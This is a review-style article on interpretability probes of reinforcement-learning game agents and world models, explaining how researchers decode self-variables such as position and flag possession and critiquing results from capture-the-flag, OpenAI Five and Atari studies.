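# Reading an agent's own state from its network: probes of game-playing agents and world models

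## How an agent's own state is read from its network

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to predict some fact from that activity alone. When the network is an agent, meaning a trained network that receives observations and chooses actions in a game, simulator or robot, the fact may concern the agent itself, such as where it stands, whether it carries an object, how much health it has left, or whether it has just hit a wall. These facts are self-variables. Researchers have recovered them, often almost perfectly, from agents that play video games or navigate mazes and houses, and from world models, which are networks that learn to predict what follows from an action. It is harder to determine how much these results reveal about the agent, which depends largely on how the researchers built the probe and what they tested it on.

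### What an agent takes in, puts out and carries along

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a new observation, sometimes with a reward, a number the agent is trained to accumulate. The agent's rule for turning observations into actions is its policy. Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, trained agents this way in 3D mazes. Their simplest agent received a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels and chose among eight actions, such as a small rotation or a push forward. It received 1 point for an apple, 2 for a strawberry and 10 for reaching the goal. It received no reward for working out its own position, so it is interesting to find that position in its activations (the numbers that the network's units take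 while it processes an input).

A single observation often doesn't fully determine the situation. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) gives the example of the video game Pong, where one frame shows the ball's position but not its velocity, so the best paddle moves can be opposite for two identical frames. Facts about the agent can also be missing from an observation. Two corridors of a maze may look alike, for example, so the agent can't tell from the image alone which one it is in. Researchers call such tasks partially observable. A good policy for them has to depend on the history $H_t$, which consists of every observation up to the present one and every action the agent has taken so far.

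In principle an agent could turn this history into a belief, a probability for every possible state of the world, $b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid H_t)$. In large or unknown environments that calculation is generally out of reach. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, describe the usual substitute for a simulated drone that must avoid other aircraft on late and patchy traffic data. The network keeps a list of numbers $z_t$ and updates it at every step from its previous value and the new observation:

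$$z_t = F(z_{t-1}, o_t).$$

This list is the recurrent state. In the drone's policy, the action depends only on $z_t$, so the past can affect the next action only through $z_t$. This makes $z_t$ the natural place to look for information that the current observation does not contain.

How much an agent relies on memory depends on the task. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross unfamiliar houses without vision, using only a sensor for their own displacement and heading. The agents reached the goal in about 95% of episodes, but success fell to nearly zero when their memory was limited to a single step.

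*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts and Bolland, 2022) measured how much information the recurrent state shares with the correct belief as training goes on. The shared information grew for variables that matter to good control and shrank for variables that do not. This gives some reason to expect that the network will encode an agent's position where position matters for the reward, and that variables describing the agent may be missing when they are irrelevant to control.

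Some agents have no recurrent state. *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (Yun, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) probes one such agent, a transformer, which takes the whole sequence of past actions as input each time it predicts the next one. The probes take the activations at the latest action as input.

### Where probes come from

The name goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked on image classifiers, took the activations $h$ of each layer separately, and trained a linear classifier on them to predict the image's category:

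$$\text{probe}(h) = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights, and the softmax function turns the probe's scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training the probe does not change the model. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points of a system. The practice is slightly older than the name. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to 2015 work by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

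A network layer can pass on or lose information about the input, but it cannot add any. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. The later layers held no more information about the picture than the pixels did, but they held it in a form that a linear classifier could use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a raw printout of a file's bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the photograph. A probe therefore measures how readable a fact is to a given kind of model. For a game-playing agent, if a health bar is on the screen, the pixels already contain the agent's health, and the open question is what form that information takes in later layers.

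### The procedure

A probing study of an agent starts after training. The researchers fix the network's weights, let the agent act, and at every step record both the network's activations and the true state from the simulator. These studies are much easier than recordings from animals because the simulator holds an exact value for nearly everything. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, did this for agents that play capture the flag. They wrote 40 yes/no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments, from 20 frames back to 20 frames ahead. The game engine supplied the answers to all 200 resulting questions for 4.5 million game situations.

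The next step is to fit the probe. For a yes/no variable, the usual probe is logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. For a choice among many places, the usual probe is the softmax classifier above; Mirowski and colleagues divided their small mazes into 50 locations and their large ones into 135. For a continuous quantity such as a coordinate, the usual probe is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights.

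The labels must be used to train only the probe, not the agent. Some studies also train the agent on such labels, as an extra task that speeds up learning. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that forage for food and water in a large grid world, and in some experiments they trained the agent to output its own position. Finding position in the memory of those agents doesn't show that they would have learned to track it without that training. The same applies to the detector in the maze study that reports whether the agent has returned to an earlier spot, even if it scores well, because the agent learned that output under supervision.

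The researchers then test the probe on data that was not used to fit it, but a careless split between training and test data can make this test misleading. The capture-the-flag agents received 15 observations a second, or 4,500 in a five-minute game. An agent that carries the flag for ten seconds produces 150 consecutive frames with the same label and very similar activations. If the researchers shuffle all frames and hold back a random fifth, almost every test frame has a neighbour in the training data from a fifteenth of a second earlier or later. A flexible probe can match the frame to its neighbour and copy the label. It can also rely on traces of the particular map or stretch of play, which won't help it detect flags in the next game. To avoid this, researchers can keep each episode whole, either all in the training data or all in the test data. Jaderberg and colleagues did so with threefold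 cross-validation. They divided the episodes into three parts and tested on each part in turn, using a probe fitted on the other two.

Other splits test narrower kinds of generalisation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted their decoders on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the last 25%. This separates most neighbouring frames, but both portions come from the same arena with the same starting point, so a good score does not show that the decoder would work in a new arena. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of a world model, used an 80/20 split of 4,000 individual frames. With so few frames and a linear probe, memorising neighbouring frames probably would not raise the score much, but it could with a dense log and a nonlinear probe.

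### A worked example, and what the scores mean

Take a toy agent whose recurrent state has three units. A logistic probe for "I carry the flag" has learned the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and the constant −0.5. At some moment the units stand at 0.9, −0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sum is

$$2(0.9) + (-1)(-0.4) + 0.5(0.6) - 0.5 = 2.0,$$

and the logistic function turns it into a probability:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.0}} \approx 0.88.$$

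At a later moment the units have values of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, so the sum is −0.7 and the probability is 0.33. Real recurrent states have hundreds or thousands of units, but the arithmetic is the same. The 0.88 is the probe's estimate, and the agent itself need not compute it.

The simplest score is accuracy, and it misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the agent carries the flag in 100 of 1,000 test frames. The probe answers "yes" 120 times and is right in 80 of them. It has made 40 false alarms and missed 20 cases, so its accuracy is 94%. A probe that always answers "no" would get 90%. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes agents for the hidden state of a small automaton, corrects for this with a measure called recovery, the share of the available headroom that the probe attains:

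$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}} = \frac{0.94 - 0.90}{0.10} = 0.4.$$

Another remedy is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right, here 80 of 120, or 0.67) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe finds, here 0.80). This gives $2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) \approx 0.73$. It is useful to see precision and recall separately as well. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of a language model that moves through a grid, the probes found the agent's true cell in 72 to 100% of cases, depending on grid size. Recall was this high partly because the probes also labelled several cells around the true one as "agent", which lowered their precision.

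Many agent studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive frame, such as one in which the agent carries the flag, than to a random negative frame, in which it does not. If two positive frames score 0.88 and 0.40 and three negative frames score 0.55, 0.33 and 0.10, the probe orders five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.91 means that the probe orders 91% of such pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, not that it is right in 91% of frames. AUROC needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no" and does not change with the share of positive frames, so it is convenient for comparing 200 game features of very different frequency. For the same reason, it can be high for a rare event even when most of the probe's alarms are false.

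For a continuous variable the common score is R², the share of the variable's variance that the probe explains. Say the agent's x-coordinate has a variance of 25 over the test data, a typical spread of five cells, and the probe's mean squared error is 1. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{25} = 0.96.$$

The same error would give an R² of only 0.75 in a small arena with a variance of 4, so R² values from different environments can't be compared directly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead report the root-mean-square error against a baseline that uses the average displacement.

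Some papers give the correlation r between predicted and true values. For a well-fitted linear probe, r is roughly the square root of R², so it looks better. The world-model reproduction, for example, reports an R² of 0.9977 and an r of 0.9988 for the agent's position. Errors of scale and offset also don't affect r. A probe that always predicted exactly half the agent's true coordinates would have a perfect r but a poor R².

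### Linear and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one or more hidden layers. It can find patterns that no weighted sum can express, but it can also compute things that the agent's network never computed.

The case for linear probes rests partly on how networks pass information along. In the agents of Mirowski and colleagues, a single linear layer turns the topmost activations into the choice of action, so the policy could also read in one step whatever a linear probe can read there. A second argument comes from a test by Hewitt and Liang, reported by Belinkov, in which probes were given random labels that they could reproduce only by memorising them. Nonlinear probes tended to do well on these too, so their high accuracy on the real labels was weaker evidence about what the activations held. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead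 that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. Both positions seem right about their own question, so a study should make clear whether it is measuring all the information in the activations or only the information available in a simple form.

When linear and MLP probes give similar results, the choice between them matters little. In the world-model reproduction, the MLP raised R² for position only from 0.9977 to 0.9994. For the language model in the grid, linear probes reconstructed the map with 39.1% accuracy, and MLP probes did better. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* takes this difference as a sign of nonlinear coding, but the MLP could also have assembled the map from information that the model never combined. One check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights.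 Yun and colleagues decoded their model's own location with 99.5% accuracy using a two-layer MLP, while the same kind of probe reached only 10.2% on an untrained copy, so the MLP alone cannot explain the high accuracy.

### Where the information could come from

Self-variables differ in how an agent could come by them, and the difference decides how surprising a successful probe is.

Some state variables are given to the agent directly, through a sensor or on the screen. The foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues receive their health, hunger, fatigue and inventory as part of each observation. A capture-the-flag player, human or artificial, can see its shield and flag status on the display. The drone's observation includes its own last two turn commands. If a probe can read such a variable from deep inside the network, the information has at least not been lost, but this is a modest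 finding because simply copying the input would produce the same result.

Other self-variables have no sensor, and the agent can only infer them from what has happened so far. The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues have no collision detector, but they receive their position after every step, so they can infer that they hit a wall when an attempt to move forward produces an unusual displacement. A linear probe on the frozen memory distinguished collisions from free movement with 98% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Similarly, the model of Yun and colleagues received only the initial layout of the grid, an instruction and its own past actions at test time, so the location the probe recovered had to come from the action sequence.

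Some probes target the agent's own future. One question in the capture-the-flag study is "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?", and Simmons-Edler and colleagues decoded where their foragers would be some number of steps ahead. The agent cannot sense its future position, and its history does not determine it, because it depends on actions the agent has yet to choose. Successful decoding does not by itself show that the agent has a plan, since a probe can get the answer right by picking up present position and heading. For example, an agent that is two metres from the door of the base and running towards it will probably be inside soon.

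Different agents can get the same variable from different sources. The blind agents get their position from a sensor, while the simplest maze agent has to work it out from images. Mirowski and colleagues saw this in their position decoder, which became uncertain whenever the game moved the agent to a new starting point and more certain again as the agent saw more images. The source can also change within one episode. The drone periodically stops receiving information about its destination, and during those gaps it can get that information only from memory.

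### Agent-centred and map-centred coordinates

An agent's surroundings can be described in two frames of reference. Map-centred (allocentric) coordinates measure position from a fixed point, such as the corner of a maze or the spot where the episode began, while agent-centred (egocentric) coordinates measure it from the agent's body. If a goal is at (10, 5) on the map and an agent at (10, 2) is facing north, the goal is three units straight ahead. If the agent turns to face east, the goal is three units to its left, though neither has moved on the map. For an agent at $p$ with heading $\theta$ and a goal at $g$, the agent-centred position of the goal is $R(-\theta)(g - p)$, where $R$ is a rotation.

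An agent's position is always zero in its own frame of reference, so decoding it requires an external origin, which differs between studies. The blind agents' positions are measured from where the episode began. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), where agents travel through street-level images of London and New York, an agent's position is the 100 by 100 metre square it occupies on the city map.

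Researchers often fit separate decoders for positions on the map and positions relative to the agent. The city study decoded the agent's map square and the direction of the goal relative to the agent. The direction decoder was off by about 60° on average, compared with 90° for a random guess. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018) decoded the goal both as a square on a 15-by-15 map and as an angle and distance from the agent. The choice of frame matters for a linear probe because converting between frames multiplies positions by sines and cosines of the heading, which no weighted sum can do. A linear probe for "the goal is to my left" might therefore fail even if the network holds the goal, the position and the heading in linear form.

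### Four claims that a probe result can suggest

Suppose a probe predicts from an agent's recurrent state whether the agent is carrying the flag, with an AUROC of 0.91 on unseen episodes. People have drawn at least four conclusions from results like this.

- The information is *present*: a probe of the stated kind can predict the variable from the activations. The score supports this directly.
- The agent *learned* it: training produced the readable form, and neither the raw input nor an untrained network of the same design would have served the probe as well.
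- The agent *uses* it: its actions depend on this part of the activations, and would change in a predictable way if someone altered it.
- The agent codes it *as its own*: something in the network marks the flag-carrier as the agent itself, as opposed to a teammate or just another object in the scene.

Showing that a probe can read a state from a network and showing that the network uses that state require separate evidence. Belinkov's review stresses that researchers train the probe separately from the original network, and that the probe's success does not show that the network relies on what the probe found. *When Does Reward Teach State?* is unusually strict about wording. It defines a recovered state as one that is "linearly recoverable from the policy's features, and nothing more", and uses a separate experiment to test whether editing the activations changes the action.

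## What capture-the-flag agents encoded about themselves

DeepMind's capture-the-flag study set the form that most probing of game agents still follows. Mirowski and colleagues had already decoded position from their maze agents. The capture-the-flag group wrote a long list of questions, many about the player itself, and probed a strong agent for the answers to all of them at several stages of its training. A preprint came out in 2018, and Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) published the final version in *Science* as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*.

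### The game and the agent

Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. To score, a player touches the flag at the opponents' base and carries it home, where its own team's flag must be in place. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag it is carrying and, after a delay, reappears ("respawns") at its own base. A flag lying away from its base is "stray" until someone touches it. A player therefore has to track several facts about itself, including whether it holds the flag, whether it is out of play and whose base it is in.

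The agent, For The Win (FTW), receives an 84 by 84 pixel image 15 times a second. A convolutional network condenses each image for two recurrent cores. The fast core's state, $h^q_t$, changes at every step, while the slow core's state, $h^p_t$, changes once every 5 to 20 steps, or about every 0.3 to 1.3 seconds. The probes take both states as input, $(h^p_t, h^q_t)$.

The agent's action depends on a random sample from a distribution that the fast core sets, so anything a probe finds only in the slow core must pass through the fast core before it can affect behaviour. The agent also has an external memory, which the probes did not read. Jaderberg and colleagues studied that memory separately by recording where the agent had been when it stored the entries it later retrieved. Early in a game on a new map, the agent mostly retrieved entries from its own recent path. Later, in almost the same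 situation, it retrieved what it had stored on entering the opponents' base. A probe would miss such information unless the agent had just read it back into its recurrent state.

### Two hundred questions

The probes for the 200 yes/no questions were balanced logistic regressions, which gave examples of the rarer answer more weight so that "yes" and "no" had equal total weight in the fit. The 4.5 million game situations amount to 1,000 full games seen by one player.

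The study defines the agent as having knowledge of a feature if a logistic regression on the agent's internal state models that feature accurately. This definition makes claims about the agent's knowledge testable, but under it, "the agent knows whether it has the flag" means only that whether it has the flag can be linearly decoded from its internal state.

The time offsets reach up to 20 frames either way, or 1.3 seconds at 15 observations a second. (If the frames are the game engine's own, which run at 60 a second, this is a third of a second.) Very little changes in a second of a five-minute game, although the supplement describes the earliest offset as the distant past.

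### What the probes found

The text of the paper gives the score for one question, whether both flags are stray. The probe reached an AUROC of 91% for the FTW agent and 70% for an agent trained by self-play, in which every player in a match is a copy of the same agent. Jaderberg and colleagues present this as an example of how well the FTW agent encoded the past. A player will seldom see both flags at once, so it would normally have to combine sightings from different moments.

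The FTW agent's state was more readable than the self-play agent's, but the comparison doesn't show which difference between the agents produced the 21-point gap. The FTW agent had a second recurrent core, an external memory, a population of 30 agents to train with and an internal reward that evolved during training. The self-play agent had none of these, and it also played much worse. In a version of the game without opponents, FTW pairs scored an average of 37 flags a match and self-play pairs scored 9.

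Repeating the probes on snapshots taken during training showed the order in which facts became readable. Facts about the agent's own base came first, then the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later tagging and the teammate's situation. The internal reward changed in a similar way. Early on it put a large weight on picking up the flag, but later that weight fell and the reward for tagging an opponent doubled. This fits the finding of Lambrechts and Bolland that a recurrent state comes to hold what good control requires. It is only a parallel, though, because the study did not test whether changing the rewards would change the order of learning.

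The agents never trained on the 200 labels, so Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that this knowledge emerged purely through reinforcement learning. However, all the agents also trained on an auxiliary task, predicting the coming reward from three consecutive observations. Much of the reward came from events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, so this task was part of what trained the agents to encode those events. The self-play agent had the same auxiliary task, so the task can't explain the gap between the two agents.

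In a second analysis, which used no probe, the researchers recorded the agent's internal states during play and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to place similar states close together. They coloured each point by the game situation at that moment. The points formed clusters that matched combinations of who had the flags, whether the agent was respawning, and what kind of room it was in. Two of these describe the agent itself. The self-play agent's states formed less coherent clusters, especially for flag possession, so the clustering does not come from the game images alone. Still, respawning moments may all look rather alike on screen, and similar images would tend to produce similar states even in a network that had learned little about respawning.

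### The untrained agent

The researchers also probed an FTW agent with random weights and charted its scores next to those of the trained agents. This comparison matters most for the claim that the agents learned something about themselves. A random recurrent network still passes a scrambled version of the screen into its state, and a linear probe can often undo some of the scrambling. The untrained agent's score on "Do I have the flag?" therefore shows how well a probe can do when the agent has learned nothing, and only the trained agent's lead over that score is evidence that training made the fact easier to read.

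The paper plots this row but never discusses it or uses it in its definition of knowledge. Under that definition, an untrained network would have knowledge of anything the screen shows clearly enough, which can't be what most readers take the word to mean. The methods section also does not specify which games the untrained network processed. An agent with random weights would hardly ever carry a flag in its own games, so the fairest comparison would feed it the recorded games of a trained agent.

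### Facts held by single neurons

The probes combine all the units in the recurrent state, but some facts could be read from just one. Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 games against a scripted opponent of medium skill and fitted a decision tree with a single split to each feature. Each tree is a rule with one unit and one threshold, such as "yes if unit 40 is above 0.3". Fitting selects the unit and threshold that leave the two resulting groups of frames as unmixed as possible, where the mixing in a group with a share $p$ of "yes" frames is $2p(1-p)$. If the rule was right in more than 97% of the 450,000 frames, the researchers called the unit distinctly selective. They found four such units in the FTW agent and two in the self-play agent.

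The best-known of these units was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After about 45,000 training games, this fact could already be decoded from many units together, and by around 200,000 games a single unit encoded it. The rating curve in DeepMind's article on the work, *Capture the Flag* (2019), shows the agent overtaking strong human players at roughly the same stage, but the study gives no evidence that the two events are connected.

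The same article's diagram includes a unit for "agent is respawning", which concerns the agent's own condition. A respawning player cannot move, so the agent could detect respawning from images that don't change when it tries to move forward, or it might recognise it from a single image.

The 97% threshold is less strict than it looks because accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. If the agent spends 2% of its time respawning, always predicting "no" is 98% accurate, so every unit in the network would pass. The paper also plots how active each selective unit is in each situation. This is a partial safeguard, because a unit that passed only because the event was rare would show overlapping distributions.

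A single unit encodes whether the agent's teammate is carrying a flag, and this code is separate from the one for the agent's own flag-carrying. That doesn't mean the fact matters more to the agent than one encoded across hundreds of units, and it doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the unit's output. Finding that out would require switching the unit off during a game to see whether the agent stopped supporting its teammate, which the study didn't do.

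### How much the screen gives away

Since the player's team, shield and flag status appear on the screen, "Do I have the flag?" may require no more than reading an icon. The agents do seem to have read the display. Jaderberg and colleagues computed how sensitive various internal quantities were to each pixel,

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_{t,ij}} \right\rVert_1,$$

where $x_{t,ij}$ is the pixel at position $ij$ and $f_t$ is the quantity of interest, such as the activation of one unit or the agent's estimate of its future reward. That estimate was sensitive to parts of the on-screen information. So was a unit that encoded whether an opponent held a flag. In the example they show, the unit was at first most sensitive to the opponent who was carrying the flag. Four steps later, after someone had tagged the carrier and the flag was back at its base, it was most sensitive to the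 display.

This example suggests that the display carried some information about the flags in general, not just the player's own. If so, even the headline result on stray flags may be partly due to reading icons. The self-play agent had the same display and scored only 70%, so the information was evidently not easy to extract. The gap between the agents may therefore partly reflect how well each one reads small symbols at low resolution, rather than how well it remembers where it last saw the flags.

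Questions about the past look safer, since the screen shows only the present. With offsets this short, however, the present answers most of them. Take a game of 4,500 frames in which the agent carries the flag once, for ten seconds or 150 frames. Now consider a probe with no access to memory, which reads the current icon and gives that as its answer to "Did I have the flag 20 frames ago?" It is wrong for the first 20 frames of the carry and for the 20 frames after it ends. It therefore finds 130 of the 150 true cases, or 87%, and raises 20 false alarms in 4,350 frames, or 0.5%. For a probe that gives only two possible scores, AUROC is

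$$\frac{1 + 0.867 - 0.005}{2} \approx 0.93.$$

So a probe with no memory could score 93% on a question about the past. By the same calculation, it would score just as high on the question about 20 frames ahead without any foresight. High scores at these offsets are evidence of memory or anticipation only where they exceed what the present state would predict. "Did I see my teammate recently?" is a better test, because the current image may not show that the agent saw its teammate once the teammate has left the field of view.

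The agent could also infer from its rewards whether it has the flag. The fast core receives the reward from the previous step as an input. The agents had no direct access to the game's list of events, but the internal reward could assign a separate value to each of 13 of them. An agent could therefore keep track of the flag with one unit that switches on at "I picked up the flag" and off at "I captured the flag" or "I am tagged with the flag". This would be using memory to track a self-variable, but the probe scores don't show whether an agent does this or just reads the icon.

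The agent's location has a visible cue too. On the indoor maps, the red team's base is red, the blue team's base is blue, empty rooms are grey and corridors are yellow, so a probe for "I am in a corridor" could succeed by detecting yellow. The colors may also explain part of the clustering by room.

"I am in my own base" is a more demanding question, and I think the most interesting of its type, because the game assigns teams at random. Red walls mean home for a red player and enemy territory for a blue one, so the answer depends on whether the wall colour matches the team colour. No weighted sum of "the walls are red" and "I am on the red team" can express that. If a linear probe can tell the two bases apart whichever team the agent is on, the network must already have combined wall colour with team membership, or tracked the agent's route from its starting point. This is a stronger finding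 than reading an icon, but random nonlinear units can produce some such combinations by accident, so the untrained agent's score matters here as well.

### OpenAI Five and the longer future

The next large study, of OpenAI Five, concerned events much further ahead. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's bases in matches of about 40 minutes. It beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. Each hero had its own LSTM, a common type of recurrent network with memory. The networks received most attributes of the game as structured data instead of pixels, so reading a hero's present condition from its recurrent state would have been unremarkable, and the hero's future was a better target.

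Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small multilayer perceptrons on the recurrent state to predict what would happen to the hero, such as whether it would reach a given place on the map, its future gold, its rank in wealth among its teammates, its kills and deaths, and whether it would destroy a tower. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's main paper on the system, reports that for nearly all these predictions the researchers blocked the training signal from flowing back into the agent, so the decoders were probes in the strict sense. The exception was the prediction of which team would win, which influenced the agent's training with a very small weight.

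Training the decoders posed a practical problem. The system learned from slices of play 34 seconds long, and an event a minute away lies outside the slice. Raiman and colleagues solved this with a label that fades with distance from the event. If $x_t$ is 1 when the event is about to occur and 0 otherwise, the label is

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t), \qquad \gamma = 1 - \tfrac{1}{900}.$$

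A slice holds 256 steps of about 0.13 seconds each. A tower that will fall in 30 seconds gets a label of about 0.78, and one that will fall in 90 seconds gets about 0.47. If a slice ends before the event happens, the decoder's prediction at the end of the slice replaces the missing label, and its value shrinks with each earlier step. Reinforcement learning uses the same method to estimate long-run reward from short stretches of experience.

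Raiman and colleagues chose a threshold for the decoders' output on 4,000 games and measured recall and F1 on another 1,000. Predictions of the team's own objectives reached their best level after about 10,000 versions of the agent, while predictions of what the enemy would destroy kept improving through the last version, number 56,000. The decoders could also make correct predictions earlier with later versions of the agent. The researchers conclude that the agent was planning its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

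The examples come from the matches against OG. In one, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. In another, the decoders stopped predicting an attack when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower. The predicted probability of a hero's death rose sharply when enemies closed in and fell as the hero escaped.

These results extend much further ahead than the 1.3 seconds of the capture-the-flag questions, but I don't think they establish planning. The decoders also predicted enemy objectives and hero deaths, which the agent does not plan. They must be using something in the recurrent state that makes these events likely, such as weak defences or nearby attackers, and they could predict the team's own attacks in the same way. Improvement over training is also ambiguous, because a policy may become more regular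 as it gets better, and regular behaviour is easier to forecast from the same information. Training the same decoders on the game data that the agent received would have been a useful check. If the recurrent state predicted a hero's next destination much better than those data did, the difference might reflect something like an intention.

### Later probes of game agents

Researchers soon applied linear probes to board games, where the questions are more about the position on the board than about the player. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 10,000 Go games with human commentary and used the activations of Go-playing agents to predict which technical terms the commentators used. Their questions came from what human players chose to comment on, whereas the capture-the-flag researchers wrote their own.

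The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* recounts how Bush and colleagues (2025) probed an agent playing the puzzle game Sokoban for its own future actions. The agent's recurrent state has the same layout as the board, with a set of activations for each square, so a linear probe could read one square's activations and predict whether the agent would step there or push a box there. This is a much more specific prediction than "I will be in the opponents' base soon", and a probe given only the agent's position and heading would be unlikely to match it over a winding route. The post then examines whether one agent's hidden state also encodes what a second agent intends to do.

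The capture-the-flag and Dota 2 read-outs are all correlational. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022) instead trains agents in a 3D virtual environment to use their own outputs as inputs, so that their reports about what they believe affect what they do. The aim is for those reports to explain the agents' behaviour faithfully. This training changes the agents, so they can't show what an ordinary agent would have encoded about itself.

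## Atari and the comparisons that a probe result needs

A high probe score doesn't show how much the agent's training contributed to it. The capture-the-flag study charted an untrained agent's scores but drew no conclusions from them. Experiments on Atari games allow a more direct comparison because they score untrained networks, learned encoders and trained agents on the same scale, with the player's own position as a separate category. On average, a linear probe could read more of the game state from an untrained network than from a trained agent.

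### State labels from console memory

The Atari 2600 console had 128 bytes of working memory, though a few cartridges added more. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) points out that these bytes must hold the complete state of a game, including the locations of all objects, the timers and the health indicators. Researchers can read the bytes from a simulator, but the simulator does not identify what each one means. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) identified the meanings of bytes in 22 games, using annotated versions of the games' program code. The resulting Atari Annotated RAM Interface gives the true value of 308 variables at every frame.

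Of these, 39 belong to the category "agent localization", which covers the x or y screen coordinate of any sprite, or movable figure, that the player controls. Some other facts about the player are in different categories. The number of lives and the oxygen level in *Seaquest* are grouped with the score and the clock, and the direction Ms. Pac-Man faces counts as miscellaneous.

Each variable is one byte, so it has up to 256 values, and the probe is a linear classifier with 256 classes. Anand and colleagues fitted each probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 others. They report F1, which treats the values as unrelated labels, so a prediction one pixel off counts as just as wrong as one on the far side of the screen. A probe can therefore have a low F1 even when its predictions are fairly close to the player's true position.

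### How well the probes located the player

Most of the networks in this study are encoders rather than agents. They turn a single frame into 256 numbers and learn without rewards or labels. The variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress and reconstruct a frame, and the pixel-prediction network learns to produce the next frame. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) and ST-DIM, the method Anand and colleagues propose, learn to tell a frame's true successor from other frames. For reference, the researchers also trained an encoder directly on the labels. The table gives the F1 for agent localization, averaged over games.

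| Source of the prediction | Frames from random play | Frames from a trained agent's play |
|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Untrained network | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| VAE | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| CPC | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Pixel prediction | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| ST-DIM | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Trained on the labels | 0.81 | 0.83 |

On random play, ST-DIM scores 0.46 higher than always guessing the most common value, and the untrained network scores 0.19 higher. So about 40% of ST-DIM's lead over guessing requires no training. The VAE's training added almost nothing. The supervised encoder shows that the frames contain the player's position and that a linear probe can read it well from 256 units, so neither the images nor the probe can explain why the other encoders score so much lower.

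The scores also depend on what an encoder was trained to do. In *Boxing*, the on-screen clock alone is nearly enough to recognise the next frame. The CPC encoder scored 0.79 for the clock but only 0.19 and 0.04 for the two coordinates of the player's own boxer. The pixel-prediction encoder scored 0.27 for the clock but 0.54 and 0.43 for the boxer, which covers many more pixels than the clock.

### Trained agents scored below untrained networks

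Anand and colleagues also probed agents they had trained for 50 million steps with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They fitted and tested the probes for both the trained agents and the untrained network on frames from the trained agents' play, so the networks saw the same kind of games. The trained agents scored 0.27 on average across all categories of variable, and the untrained network scored 0.38. The untrained network scored higher in 20 of the 22 games and the same in *Asteroids*. The trained agent did better only in *Tennis*, with 0.66 against 0.25. The paper does not give separate agent-localization scores for this comparison.

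Some of these agents had learned very little. The agent for *Montezuma's Revenge* never scored a point, and its features reached an F1 of 0.07, compared with 0.68 for the untrained network. But the *Pong* agent won by 21 points, the largest possible margin, and its features reached only 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the untrained network. An agent can hardly play *Pong* that well without responding to the position of its paddle. Its features may have scored low because choosing between moving up and moving down requires only the paddle's height relative to the ball, so the network can discard the absolute height that the console's memory records. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they call the results preliminary.

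### Hiding part of the screen

Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, repeated the encoder experiments on 20 games with random noise over 40% of each frame. The encoders still saw one frame at a time and had no memory, so the experiments tested whether they could read a damaged image, not whether they could remember earlier frames.

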